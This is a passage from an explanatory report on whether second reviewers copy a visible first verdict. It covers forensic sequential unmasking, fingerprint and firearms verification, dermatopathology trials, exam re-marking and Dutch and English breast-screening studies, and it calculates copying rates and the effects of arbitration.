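After the reveal, the re-graders corrected seven wrong verdicts and changed four right ones to wrong. The net gain of three could easily be luck. If each of the 11 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as seven to four would occur more than half the time.

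*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The programmer was right and the advice wrong on 14 programs, and the programmer switched to the wrong answer on 4 of them. On another 12, the programmer was wrong and the advice right, and the programmer kept the wrong answer on 5. Someone who always knew which of the two verdicts to trust would have judged 92 programs correctly.

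After the reveal, the programmer and the student are both wrong on 12 programs. They made the same mistake independently on eight of these, and the programmer copied the student's mistake on the other four. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) points out that a record of public answers can hide this difference, and that recording the initial judgements and the reveals makes it visible.

The final labels are more accurate than the blinded ones, but they give a worse estimate of how many errors the student made. The student was wrong on 22 programs, and the programmer disagreed with the student on 26 before the reveal and 15 afterwards. Some of the 26 disagreements come from the programmer's own errors, but the team can adjust for those.

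Most teams won't have the full tests, so they would know only that 11 of the 26 disagreements disappeared, a copying rate of 0.42, and not which changes were improvements. They could ask another blinded expert to grade those 11 programs. The rate also comes from a re-grader who had already committed to an answer, so it might be higher for one who sees the verdict from the start.

### Linear sequential unmasking

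Forensic scientists have worked out a similar procedure in more detail. A crime-scene sample may contain several people's DNA or be partly degraded, and an analyst who already knows the suspect's DNA profile may interpret the sample to fit that profile. In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed that the analyst interpret the sample before seeing the suspect's profile. The analyst records which genetic variants the sample contains, how many people contributed to it and whether the test may have missed anything, and lists the variants that would include or exclude a person as a possible contributor.

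Next the analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and calculates how common the remaining possible profiles are in the population. The analyst sees the suspect's profile last. A case manager who knows the whole case decides what to test and keeps irrelevant information from the analyst.

Sequential unmasking let analysts revise their first interpretation as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) thought this too permissive, because documenting a biased change makes it easier to see but doesn't prevent it. They didn't want to forbid changes either, since the suspect's sample can alert an examiner to a real oversight. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, keeps the order but limits revision. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or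 let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it.

A third option limits revisions according to the confidence that examiners record before they see the suspect's sample. They could revise a tentative judgement fairly easily, but changing a confident one might require a blind review by another examiner, or the laboratory might not allow it. If the first analysis contains many low-confidence judgements, several examiners could analyse the evidence independently and agree on an interpretation before any of them sees the suspect's sample.

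A team that re-grades labels probably needs these limits less, because it keeps the blinded label even if the final label differs. In the example, a ban on changes would have left the programmer with 80 right answers instead of 83.

Forensic examiners have to see the suspect's sample at some point to compare it with the evidence, but they don't have to see a colleague's verdict. In *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) score case information from 1 to 5 and recommend showing high-scoring information late or not at all. They suggest scoring another examiner's decision 4 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance, and they favour verification by someone who doesn't know the first conclusion. The 5 makes sense if the verifier's job is to corroborate independently, but less sense if it is to decide the case.

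Quigley-McBride and colleagues' advice on fingerprint databases is closer to judging first and seeing the verdict afterwards. These databases return a ranked list of possible matches, and the ranking can influence the examiner. The researchers suggest that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the list. The examiner would compare the prints, then see the original ranking, and would have to document and justify any change of judgement.

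Some forensic scientists thought there wasn't yet enough evidence for the proposal. In a reply to Krane and colleagues, Jeffrey Wells wrote that nobody knew how common the bias was in DNA analysis, and that laboratories adopting the policy wouldn't know whether it had helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner, objected that half of the eight studies Krane's group cited had tested students, and warned that an untested remedy might cause worse problems. The group answered that some of those students were qualified examiners, that the procedure costs virtually nothing, and that people who deny the bias should have to prove its absence. That is a reasonable argument for trying the procedure, but it doesn't show that it works.

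### Relabelling texts in WhoSaidIt

Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, applied part of this procedure at the language-learning company Duolingo. Their labels record what a short text implies about its speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. They had about 195,000 texts with unreliable labels, too many to relabel, so they ran a language model on part of the collection and selected a subset in which the model disagreed with the existing label on about two-thirds of the texts.

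One trained annotator per language relabelled the subset without seeing the model's answers. A senior expert then checked random items and some of the disagreements between annotator and model. The expert decided the final label, keeping the annotator's unless there was clear evidence against it.

This arrangement gives the two judgements to different people, so the annotators never have to overturn their own recorded answers. The rule for unclear cases helps keep the labels from drifting towards the model's answers, though it also preserves some of the annotators' mistakes. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the order affected the labels. They also don't say whether the annotators could see the old labels, which matters if the aim is to find out how often the old labels were wrong.

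The subset is unsuitable for that purpose anyway because of how they chose it. Suppose the model disagrees with 10% of the old labels, and 40% of those labels are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. The error rate across all the old labels is then 5.8%, but it would be about 27% in a subset with two disagreements for every agreement. Researchers who know how they sampled can correct for this by weighting the items. Gao and colleagues also refined the labelling rules between the two rounds, so a changed label doesn't necessarily mean the original annotator made a mistake.

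### Comparisons with showing the cue at once

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of this order on experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI tool. One group saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other group recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise their own.

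The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed an answer when it disagreed. Although the AI was more accurate than they were, the group that saw its answers immediately was only marginally more accurate, because that group also accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Nineteen people is a small sample. The researchers also chose many images on which radiologists had disagreed, so the order of judging may matter less on ordinary images.

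Studies of non-experts are slightly more favourable to judging first. Of three earlier studies that Fogliato and colleagues cite, one found a marginal gain in accuracy, one found no difference, and one found less reliance on wrong advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a rationale for it. Those who judged before seeing the AI's recommendation were more accurate, mainly when the recommendation was wrong.

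*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports a similar advantage in legal judgements when the AI was wrong, and no reliable difference when it was right. However, it compared judgements that people made before seeing the AI's assessment with judgements that others made after seeing it. This is evidence that the blinded label is unaffected by the AI's mistakes, which is unsurprising, but not that the final label is.

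Judging first may not protect the final label if the later information is persuasive enough. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants determined the manner of death in cases of a single gunshot wound. They changed their autopsy-based conclusions to fit the circumstances of the case, and the order of presentation made no difference. This isn't necessarily bias, because the autopsy contributes relatively little to the decision in such cases. But only the participants' first conclusions would measure what they had learned from the autopsy alone.

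### Objections and replies

Fogliato and colleagues found that judging twice took no longer overall than judging once, though they didn't ask for written reasons, which would add some time. A team can save effort by revealing the verdict only when it differs from the re-grader's. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) did this after a trial with ten students in which nobody changed an answer that the advice confirmed. In the 100-program example, this would cut the reveals from 100 to 26.

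A harder problem is that people tend to stick to an answer they have recorded. Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons, including reluctance to waste earlier effort and a preference for evidence that supports an existing view. If the programmer ignores a real bug that the student found, the final label is worse than it needed to be. The blinded label is unaffected, so the problem affects the decision on the case but not the measurement of the student. Giving the final decision to someone else, as in WhoSaidIt, should help.

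Re-graders may also rush the first pass if they know they will see the verdict afterwards. This makes the timing result from the veterinary study less reassuring, since radiologists who judge twice in the same total time may have looked less carefully at first. A team could reveal the verdict on only a random selection of items, so that any first judgement might be final. It could also mix in items with known answers to check how accurate the blinded labels are. People may also skim the advice when it appears, which is why *More Isn't Always Better* made participants pick out the features the AI had highlighted.

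None of this works if the cue leaks before the re-grader has judged. The paper forms used in English breast screening can leak it, and Krane and colleagues warn that a case manager may reveal something by accident. The US National Institute of Justice describes how hard it is in practice to shield examiners from biasing information while giving them everything they need for the analysis. Even when the name is hidden, the writing style may reveal the source.

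Some leaks come from the procedure itself. Re-graders who know that most items in their batch were selected because a model disputed the label have reason to doubt the label before reading the text. If the software reveals each verdict immediately, the programmer will learn after a few dozen programs that this student approves almost everything, and will start to guess the next verdict. Revealing the verdicts only at the end of a batch avoids this, though by then the programmer may need to reread the code.

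## Whether experts follow a verdict they can see

To find out whether a colleague's verdict influences an expert, researchers need to know what the expert would have said without it. They can ask the expert to grade the same item twice, first without the verdict and then with it, far enough apart for the expert to forget the item. Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues did this in a randomised trial, reported in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), and found that seeing a verdict influenced experts even when it was wrong.

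### The dermatopathology trial

The trial's 149 participants were dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease by examining tissue under a microscope. They looked at biopsies of melanocytic lesions, growths of pigment cells that range from harmless moles to melanoma. The researchers divided 90 biopsies into five sets of 18 and randomly assigned each participant one set. Each diagnosis fell into one of five classes, from I (benign) to V (the more advanced invasive melanomas).

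In the first phase, the participants saw no earlier diagnosis. At least 12 months later, they received the same slides again without knowing it, according to the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*. This time, they saw another dermatopathologist's diagnosis for a random subset of cases. For the other cases, which served as the control, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available. The two phases produced 5,322 diagnoses.

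The earlier diagnoses were real ones from qualified dermatopathologists, but the researchers chose ones that always differed from the participant's own first-phase diagnosis. They randomised whether the participant saw a more severe or a less severe diagnosis.

The control cases matter because pathologists sometimes change their minds about a slide without prompting. When participants saw a more severe diagnosis, they were 1.52 times as likely as in the control cases to make their own diagnosis more severe (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). When they saw a less severe one, they were 1.38 times as likely to make theirs less severe (1.19 to 1.59). The intervals overlap, so seeing a more severe diagnosis may not have a stronger effect than seeing a less severe one.

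We can't tell from these ratios how many diagnoses changed. If 20% of the control diagnoses had become more severe, a ratio of 1.52 would raise that to about 30%, or 10 extra changes per 100 cases. If all 10 matched the colleague's class, the copying rate would be 10 of the remaining 80, or about 0.13. The 20% is only illustrative, and a higher figure would give a higher copying rate.

### When the visible verdict is wrong

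Seeing another diagnosis also swayed participants whose first diagnosis was right, meaning that it matched the reference diagnosis a panel of specialists had agreed on. The diagnosis they saw always differed from their own, so in these cases it was wrong. MDedge reports that after seeing a more severe diagnosis, participants who had been right were 1.96 times as likely as in the control cases to change to a more severe one, and those who had been wrong were 1.46 times as likely. For changes to a less severe diagnosis, the ratios were 1.37 and 1.32.

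These results don't show that wrong verdicts influence experts more than right ones. Correct diagnoses probably change less often on their own, and doubling a small number of changes can add fewer than increasing a large number by half. The interval around 1.96 is also wide, from 1.31 to 2.93.

The trial also does not show whether second opinions get worse on balance when the first diagnosis is visible. The researchers showed participants only diagnoses that differed from their own earlier ones, so a participant who had been right could only be misled. In ordinary practice, the first pathologist is often right too, and seeing a correct diagnosis might keep the second pathologist from giving a wrong one.

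Before the trial, 31% of the participants said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them, and the rest said they were somewhat influenced. MDedge reports that seeing a more severe earlier diagnosis raised the chance of moving up to a more severe diagnosis by a factor of 1.29 in the first group and 1.64 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. For moves down, the two groups were nearly identical. In Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022), Elmore said that doctors are unaware of their own biases. That may be slightly too strong, since the increase was smaller in the first group and a larger trial might have confirmed the difference. But a team can't solve the problem by choosing re-graders who say they ignore the first verdict.

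Elmore and colleagues think the true effect may be larger than they measured. All the participants were experienced specialists, who may be more confident than other pathologists, and they may have taken extra care because they knew they were in a study. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) adds that some may have kept notes from the first phase and relied on those instead of the diagnosis they were shown.

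The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggested to the University of Washington that the effect was large because these biopsies are very hard to diagnose. She also pointed out that hard cases need a second opinion most.

### More agreement, but no change in accuracy

A related study by some of the same researchers used first opinions without selecting them by whether the next reviewer would have agreed. *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of getting three opinions on each of 100 biopsies. In one, three dermatopathologists worked independently. In the other, the second reviewer saw the first diagnosis, and the third saw both earlier ones. The final diagnosis was the class that at least two reviewers chose, or the middle one if all three differed.

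| | Three blinded reviewers | Later reviewers see earlier diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three in the same class | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three in the same class, when the final diagnosis is wrong | 19.0% | 29.9% |

A single reviewer was right 65.3% of the time, so extra opinions helped a little, and about equally whether or not the reviewers were blinded. The result was the same for the 45 cases on which the first reviewers were most likely to want a second opinion. This is strong evidence against the view that showing the first verdict must lead to worse decisions. However, the study can't exclude a difference of two or three percentage points, and the blinded and non-blinded groups were largely different people who were not randomly assigned.

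The visible diagnoses reduced the share of cases with any disagreement among the three reviewers from 50.1% to 40.2%, a drop of about a fifth. Accuracy stayed the same, so some of the lost disagreements must have been useful and others not.

This matters to teams that treat unanimity as a sign of a reliable label. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that unanimous diagnoses were wrong about 12% of the time with blinded reviewers and about 15% with non-blinded ones. Third reviewers who could see the earlier diagnoses were also 0.56 points more confident, on a six-point scale, when they agreed with both. Part of that extra confidence is reasonable, because people also agree more on easy cases.

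Kerr and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, for instance with a blinded review followed by a discussion if the pathologists disagree. Most of their participants already do something similar as consultants. They look at the slides, then read the first opinion before settling on a diagnosis.

### Re-marking exam scripts

Examination boards have tested the same question on school exams. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark copies of 200 scripts, half of them with the original examiners' marks and comments removed. Removing the marks and comments considerably changed how closely the new marks agreed with the old ones.

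Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, measured the size of the difference using 200 scripts in Classical Greek and 200 in English. In each subject, two senior or experienced examiners re-marked 100 scripts with the original marks and comments visible and another 100 without them.

| | Greek, marks hidden | Greek, marks visible | English, marks hidden | English, marks visible |
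|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mark as the original | 17% | 50% | 3% | 36% |
| Average difference from the original, in marks | 1.97 | 0.67 | 5.64 | 1.84 |
| Difference above 10% of the available marks | 2.5% | 0% | 51.5% | 11.5% |

Visible marks reduced the average difference by about two-thirds in both subjects. Measured in marks, the reduction was much larger in English (3.8 out of 40) than in Greek (1.3 out of 60), because English answers leave more room for opinion. This fits the psychologist Donald Laming's suggestion, reported in *Examiners annotations practice and purpose*, that earlier annotations influence an examiner most where the mark scheme leaves room for doubt.

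The English examiners were also more lenient than the original markers, whose marks averaged 22.1. The examiners gave an average of 25.3 when they couldn't see the original marks and 22.7 when they could. An exam board checking whether the first markers had been too harsh would have missed about 80% of the difference if it had let the examiners see the original marks.

Nobody knows the correct mark for an English essay, so this doesn't mean that the visible marks made the new ones less accurate. Vidal Rodeiro suggests that the examiners may have been unable to ignore the earlier marks, or may have seen from the comments why the original marker gave them and agreed. Her study can't separate these explanations because the examiners saw both the marks and the comments. She also cites an argument that comments direct the second examiner's attention, making them more likely to miss what the first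 examiner missed.

Seeing the original marks may have helped. Two less experienced examiners in each subject also re-marked the scripts without seeing any earlier marks. In English, their marks correlated at 0.74 with the re-marks made with the original marks visible, and at 0.68 with those made without. In Greek, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.95. An examiner who sees the original mark may combine it with their own judgement, cancelling some of the noise in each, which would explain the higher correlations. But the differences are small and could be due to chance.

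Reduced effort doesn't seem to explain the results. Some examiners expected to be faster when the marks were visible, but they marked five or six scripts an hour either way. Showing the English marks saved time later, by leaving the principal examiner 80 fewer large differences to resolve. At about five scripts an hour, that is 16 hours of work. The re-marking took roughly 36 hours, so the saving is much larger than the 7% estimated earlier for breast screening.

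### Fingerprints and bullets

In fingerprint work, a second examiner often verifies the first one's conclusion. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for potential contextual bias effects during the verification stage*, divided fingerprint specialists into three groups. The control group received no information about earlier conclusions. The second group got a report that suggested conclusions. An internationally recognised expert falsely presented the case and the conclusions to the third group as his own.

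The second and third groups made significantly fewer mistakes than the control group and reached fewer definite conclusions. If the specialists had simply followed the suggestions, these two groups should have made more mistakes whenever a suggestion was wrong. Laypeople in a similar experiment, however, tended to make wrong judgements, especially when the prompt suggested a wrong answer.

This is the clearest exception to the dermatopathology result, but the specialists became more cautious, so it doesn't show that they ignored the suggestions. Fingerprint examiners can avoid both error and open disagreement by declining to reach a conclusion, whereas every diagnosis in the skin trial fell into one of five classes. The drawback of an inconclusive result is that the laboratory still doesn't know whether the prints match.

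Two other fingerprint experiments gave experts information that cast doubt on their own past decisions. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, showed experts pairs of prints they had matched before. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* says that the experts learned of an erroneous match in an earlier evaluation, and that many then changed their own "match" to "no match" or "cannot decide".

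In the other experiment, by Dror and Charlton (2006), examiners believed that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17% of their own earlier judgements, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. This result bears only indirectly on second grading, because a confession or an alibi is not a colleague's verdict. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* also points out that examiners sometimes change their decisions without any biasing information, so the 17% isn't the size of the effect.

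The strongest reported effect on agreement comes from firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, found only one empirical study of verification in this field. In that study, which used European casework, the odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when that examiner was blinded. If blinded examiners disagree in fewer than 40% of cases, this corresponds to a copying rate between 0.7 and 0.8.

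The effect was stronger when the first examiner had a higher professional status, such as permission to testify in court. Scurich and Albright call this clear evidence of bias. It does look like deference, but some of that deference may be sensible, because higher-status examiners may be right more often. The study couldn't test whether they were, because nobody knew the correct answers in these cases.

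Scurich and Albright also describe an examiner who wrongly matched bullets in a 2023 proficiency test. A qualified colleague who knew the conclusion checked it and agreed without further discussion. About one in five examiners made the same mistake on each of the three difficult bullets in that test, so a blinded colleague might have made it too, though probably not as readily.

### Radiology outside breast screening

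Elsewhere in radiology, the evidence is much thinner. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* found too little data to combine the studies in a meta-analysis. In one study of abdominal CT scans, a second reader who could see the first report disagreed with it in 17% of cases, and 3% of patients had their treatment changed. In three studies of CT scans after injuries, the second reading differed from the first in 26% to 37% of cases. In one of these, a second reader who could see the first reading changed the care of only 2.3% of patients.

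These figures show that radiologists don't always copy the first report they see. Measuring how many disagreements that report prevented would require blinded readings of comparable scans. The gap between 17% and 3% isn't evidence of copying, since many discrepancies on a scan are too minor to affect treatment.

Hiding the first report is at least practical. In *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, a study of scans from patients with a bone marrow cancer, two specialist radiologists gave second opinions without seeing the original reports. A medical student removed the reports and made sure that neither radiologist had already been involved in reinterpreting the scan. But the study did not compare these opinions with those of radiologists who had the reports.

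### Expertise, difficulty and direction

Expertise seems to protect people from some errors without making them independent of a verdict they can see. Fingerprint specialists resisted wrong suggestions better than laypeople did, but experienced dermatopathologists still moved towards wrong diagnoses. MDedge reports that neither their years of experience nor how often they gave second opinions made a difference. The examiners who closely followed the original marks were also senior or experienced.

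Harder judgements probably leave more room for influence, as the comparison of English with Greek suggests. However, the two subjects had different examiners and mark schemes, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the difference.

Visible verdicts shifted experts' judgements in different directions. Dermatopathologists moved towards both more severe and less severe diagnoses, whereas the breast-screening readers studied by Cooper and colleagues followed visible recalls but not visible "normal" verdicts. Fingerprint specialists moved away from definite conclusions. The dermatopathologists' shift towards less severe diagnoses is the most worrying result for wrongful approvals, because it suggests that a reassuring verdict can lead an expert to drop a justified concern.

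None of these experiments separates anchoring from reasonable updating. The diagnoses and marks came from qualified people, so experts had some reason to take them seriously. Showing experts random verdicts would help, as would using items whose correct answers are known for certain. Exam scripts and firearms casework don't provide such answers.

In the programmer's case, by contrast, the first grader is a less experienced student. If status matters as much as it did among the firearms examiners, an experienced programmer should follow the student less readily than a dermatopathologist follows a peer. The programmer can also run more tests, whereas a pathologist who doubts a diagnosis may have only the same slide to look at. It is still unclear whether programmers would run those tests after seeing "correct, 100%".

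## Whether blinding the second reader improves breast screening

Experts often follow a verdict they can see, but that doesn't necessarily make their decisions worse. When Kerr and colleagues compared blinded and non-blinded reviews of skin biopsies, the non-blinded reviewers agreed more often, and the final diagnoses were about equally accurate. Breast screening allows a stricter test because programmes read very large numbers of mammograms and a cancer that both readers miss is often found later. Doctors call a cancer that appears after a normal result and before the next screening an interval cancer.

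Two large studies have compared blinded with non-blinded second reading. A Dutch programme recalled more women when the second reader was blinded, whereas English centres recalled fewer. Much of this difference is explained by what each programme does when its readers disagree.

*From training to audit* (Geertse, 2026), a thesis on the performance of screening radiologists, lists the usual measures. The recall rate is the share of screenings that lead to further tests, the cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 screenings, and the positive predictive value is the share of recalls that turn out to be cancer. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening finds. Radiologists who recall women more readily tend to find more cancers but raise more false alarms. Interval cancers often have a poorer prognosis, while false alarms cause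 anxiety and can put women off later screening.

### The Dutch comparison

Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015), in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity*, studied 87,487 consecutive screenings in the south of the Netherlands between July 2009 and July 2011, with two years of follow-up. Second readers were blinded to the first reader's decision in alternate months. The programme recalled a woman whenever the two radiologists disagreed. The interval cancer figures below come from Cooper and colleagues' summary of the study.

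| | Blinded (44,491 screenings) | Non-blinded (42,996 screenings) |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| False alarms, as a share of all screenings | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screenings | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 screenings | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 76% |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 23% |

The difference in cancers found could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but the difference in sensitivity probably isn't (p = 0.01). Both measures are based on the same cancers, but the number found depends partly on how many women in each group happen to have cancer. Sensitivity removes that source of noise by dividing by the number of cancers in the group. The two groups had similar totals, 8.9 and 8.6 cancers per 1,000 screenings, as expected when the method changes every month.

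Monthly alternation is a strong design for a working screening programme. Both groups came from the same region over the same two years, so differences between hospitals or populations can't easily explain the result. However, the radiologists knew which months were blinded and may have read more carefully when they couldn't rely on a colleague's opinion. Any difference this made would still be an effect of blinding, but not of preventing second readers from copying the first.

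Sensitivity can also overstate a programme's benefit, because it rises when screening finds cancers that would never have harmed the woman. In the later Dutch study by Coolen and colleagues, 59% of the invasive cancers that only the second reader caught were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader caught. But Klompenhouwer and colleagues' blinded group also had 0.6 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 screenings. A rough calculation from the rates gives that difference a p-value of about 0.04, so at least some of the extra cancers found would probably have caused harm.

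Blinded reading led to 44 more recalls and detected 9 more cancers per 10,000 women. About one in five of the extra recalls therefore found a cancer, nearly as high a share as among all recalls. Klompenhouwer and colleagues concluded that programmes should use blinded reading despite the additional false alarms.

Some of those false alarms led to a biopsy. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, counted the biopsies that followed the same screenings. Per 1,000 screenings, hospitals carried out 7.5 ultrasound-guided biopsies after blinded reading and 6.0 after non-blinded reading. For biopsies guided by X-ray images, the figures were 8.1 and 6.6. Blinded reading also led to more benign biopsies, which found no cancer: 2.6 against 1.4 in the ultrasound-guided group, and 5.9 against 4.7 in the X-ray-guided group. In 10,000 women,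 blinded reading therefore found 9 more cancers but led to about 35 more false alarms and 24 more benign biopsies. Many people would accept that, but a programme that already struggles to see recalled women promptly might not.

### What happened to the missing disagreements

The Dutch team later analysed 84,927 of these screenings in more detail. The readers disagreed on 830 of 43,184 blinded screenings and 346 of 41,743 non-blinded ones, which is 19.2 and 8.3 per 1,000. The copying rate is therefore

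c = (19.2 − 8.3) / 19.2 = 0.57

and more than half of the disagreements disappeared when the second reader could see the first verdict.

Both readers recalled 14.4 women per 1,000 in the blinded group and 20.2 in the non-blinded group. At least one reader recalled 33.6 per 1,000 in the blinded group and 28.5 in the non-blinded group. So of the disagreements missing from the non-blinded group, roughly 5.8 per 1,000 became joint recalls and roughly 5.2 became joint "normal" verdicts.

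The joint "normal" verdicts explain the lower sensitivity. Under the Dutch rule, the programme recalls every woman the first reader wants to recall, whatever the second reader thinks. If the first readers worked the same way in both kinds of month, the missing recalls must be of women whom the first reader had cleared but a blinded second reader would have recalled. Second readers apparently dropped some of their concerns after seeing "normal", and some of those women had cancer. This is similar to the programmer who suspects a bug but passes the program after seeing the student's verdict of "correct".

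### One mammogram under two rules

Suppose a mammogram shows a small shadow. Dr A would recall the woman and Dr B would not, but whichever of them reads second copies any verdict they can see. Whether she is recalled depends on who reads first, whether the second reader is blinded, and how the programme handles disagreements.

| First reader | Second reader | Programme recalls on any disagreement | Programme arbitrates disagreements |
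|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A: "recall" | Dr B, blinded: "normal" | Recalled | Arbitrator decides |
| Dr A: "recall" | Dr B, copying: "recall" | Recalled | Recalled |
| Dr B: "normal" | Dr A, blinded: "recall" | Recalled | Arbitrator decides |
| Dr B: "normal" | Dr A, copying: "normal" | Sent home | Sent home |

If any disagreement between the readers means recall, copying affects whether a woman is recalled only when Dr A copies a "normal" and she is sent home. Under this rule, blinding can therefore add recalls but can't remove any.

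With arbitration, copying a recall matters too, because the two readers then agree and no arbitrator sees the shadow. Blinding may save a woman with a harmless shadow an unnecessary hospital visit, but it could also let the arbitrator dismiss a cancer, so it isn't automatically the safer choice.

The net effect on recalls depends on which verdicts second readers copy. Per 1,000 women, let x be the disagreements that copying turns into joint recalls and y those that it turns into joint "normals". If arbitrators recall a share q of disputed cases, blinding changes the number of recalls by

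- +y, if every disagreement means recall
- q × y − (1 − q) × x, if an arbitrator decides

For the Dutch screenings, x is about 5.8 and y about 5.2. A third radiologist whom the team asked to settle the blinded disagreements would have recalled about 40% of them. Blinding should then add about 5 recalls per 1,000 under the programme's own rule and remove about 1.4 with arbitration.

### The Dutch screenings with a third reader

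The team's two retrospective analyses come close to this prediction. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues had the third radiologist judge only disagreements over low-suspicion findings, about 7% of which are cancer. In the other analysis, the third radiologist judged every disagreement. The last row shows its results, as reported by Cooper and colleagues.

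| Rule for disagreements | Recalled, blinded | Recalled, non-blinded | Sensitivity, blinded | Sensitivity, non-blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall every woman | 3.4% | 2.8% | 83.2% | 76.0% |
| Third reader judges low-suspicion findings | 2.8% | 2.5% | 81.2% | 74.6% |
| Third reader judges all | 2.2% | 2.3% | 76.0% | 72.7% |

Every row uses the same women and the same two original readings, and only the rule for handling disagreements differs. If every disagreement leads to recall, blinding adds about six recalls per 1,000 women. If the third reader judges every disagreement, blinding may lead to one fewer recall per 1,000, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

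Arbitration also removes much of the sensitivity gained by blinding. With blinded reading, sensitivity falls from 83.2% to 76.0% when the third reader judges every disagreement, because that reader dismisses some cancers that one of the original readers had found. The remaining advantage over non-blinded reading, 3.3 percentage points, is too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

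The middle row, blinded reading with arbitration of low-suspicion findings, looks best. It recalls 2.8% of women, the same as non-blinded reading without arbitration, and finds 81% of the cancers instead of 76%. Klompenhouwer and colleagues recommend this kind of arbitration whether or not the second reader is blinded. However, the third radiologist's decisions had no consequences for the women. An arbitrator might dismiss fewer cases if a mistake could send a woman home with cancer.

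*Screening-detected breast cancers* reports on real screening decisions in Norway's programme. Independent readers disagreed on 54,447 of 1,033,870 screenings, and consensus meetings dismissed 40,312 of those cases. The women recalled after a disagreement had 1,326 cancers, almost a quarter of all the cancers the programme found. Among the dismissed cases, 117 interval cancers later appeared.

Those 117 cancers are about 2% of all those that screening found or consensus dismissed, whereas the Dutch third reader dismissed nearly 9% of the cancers that blinded reading found. The Norwegian figure leaves out dismissed cancers that did not appear until a later screening, so the true gap is smaller. Even so, real consensus meetings may well dismiss fewer cancers than the Dutch analysis suggests, though they still dismiss some. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004) had already warned in *Independent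 Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* that a panel may not detect every lesion that later proves malignant.

A programme's choice of arbitrator therefore affects how useful blinding is. England's *Arbitration guidance*, which rests on expert opinion, treats arbitration as a different skill from reading mammograms and emphasises specificity, the ability to clear women who don't have cancer. An arbitrator chosen for specificity should be good at removing false alarms, but it is less clear that they will confirm a faint cancer that only one reader saw.

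### The English data

Cooper and colleagues used records from an English trial originally about fatigue and the order in which radiologists read mammograms. It covered 1,119,191 women at 43 centres between December 2012 and November 2014. Fourteen centres used blinded second reading, 23 did not, and six used both. All sent disagreements to arbitration, and some also arbitrated cases in which both readers wanted to recall the woman.

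When the first reader recalled a woman, blinded second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases and non-blinded ones in 33.0%. If the visible verdict caused the difference, the copying rate is

c = (38.6 − 33.0) / 38.6 = 0.15

In Cooper and colleagues' statistical model, blinding made practically no difference after the first reader's "normal" verdict. For a woman at her first screening, the estimated chance that the second reader would recall her was 2.33% with blinding and 2.32% without. These estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with a copying rate of about a tenth, but not with an effect close to the size of the Dutch one.

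It isn't clear why Dutch second readers apparently followed "normal" verdicts and English ones did not. The rules for handling disagreement may be part of the reason. A Dutch second reader who disagreed with a "normal" sent the woman straight to hospital, whereas an English one sent her mammogram to an arbitrator, so the Dutch reader had more reason to hesitate. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. The English comparison is also less reliable because it is mainly between different centres.

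But differences between centres probably don't explain why English second readers agreed more often with the first reader's recalls when they could see them. If blinded second readers were generally less willing to recall women, they should also have recalled fewer of the women whom the first reader had cleared, and they didn't. The first readers' recalls were also slightly more accurate where the second reader was blinded, which should have increased agreement there.

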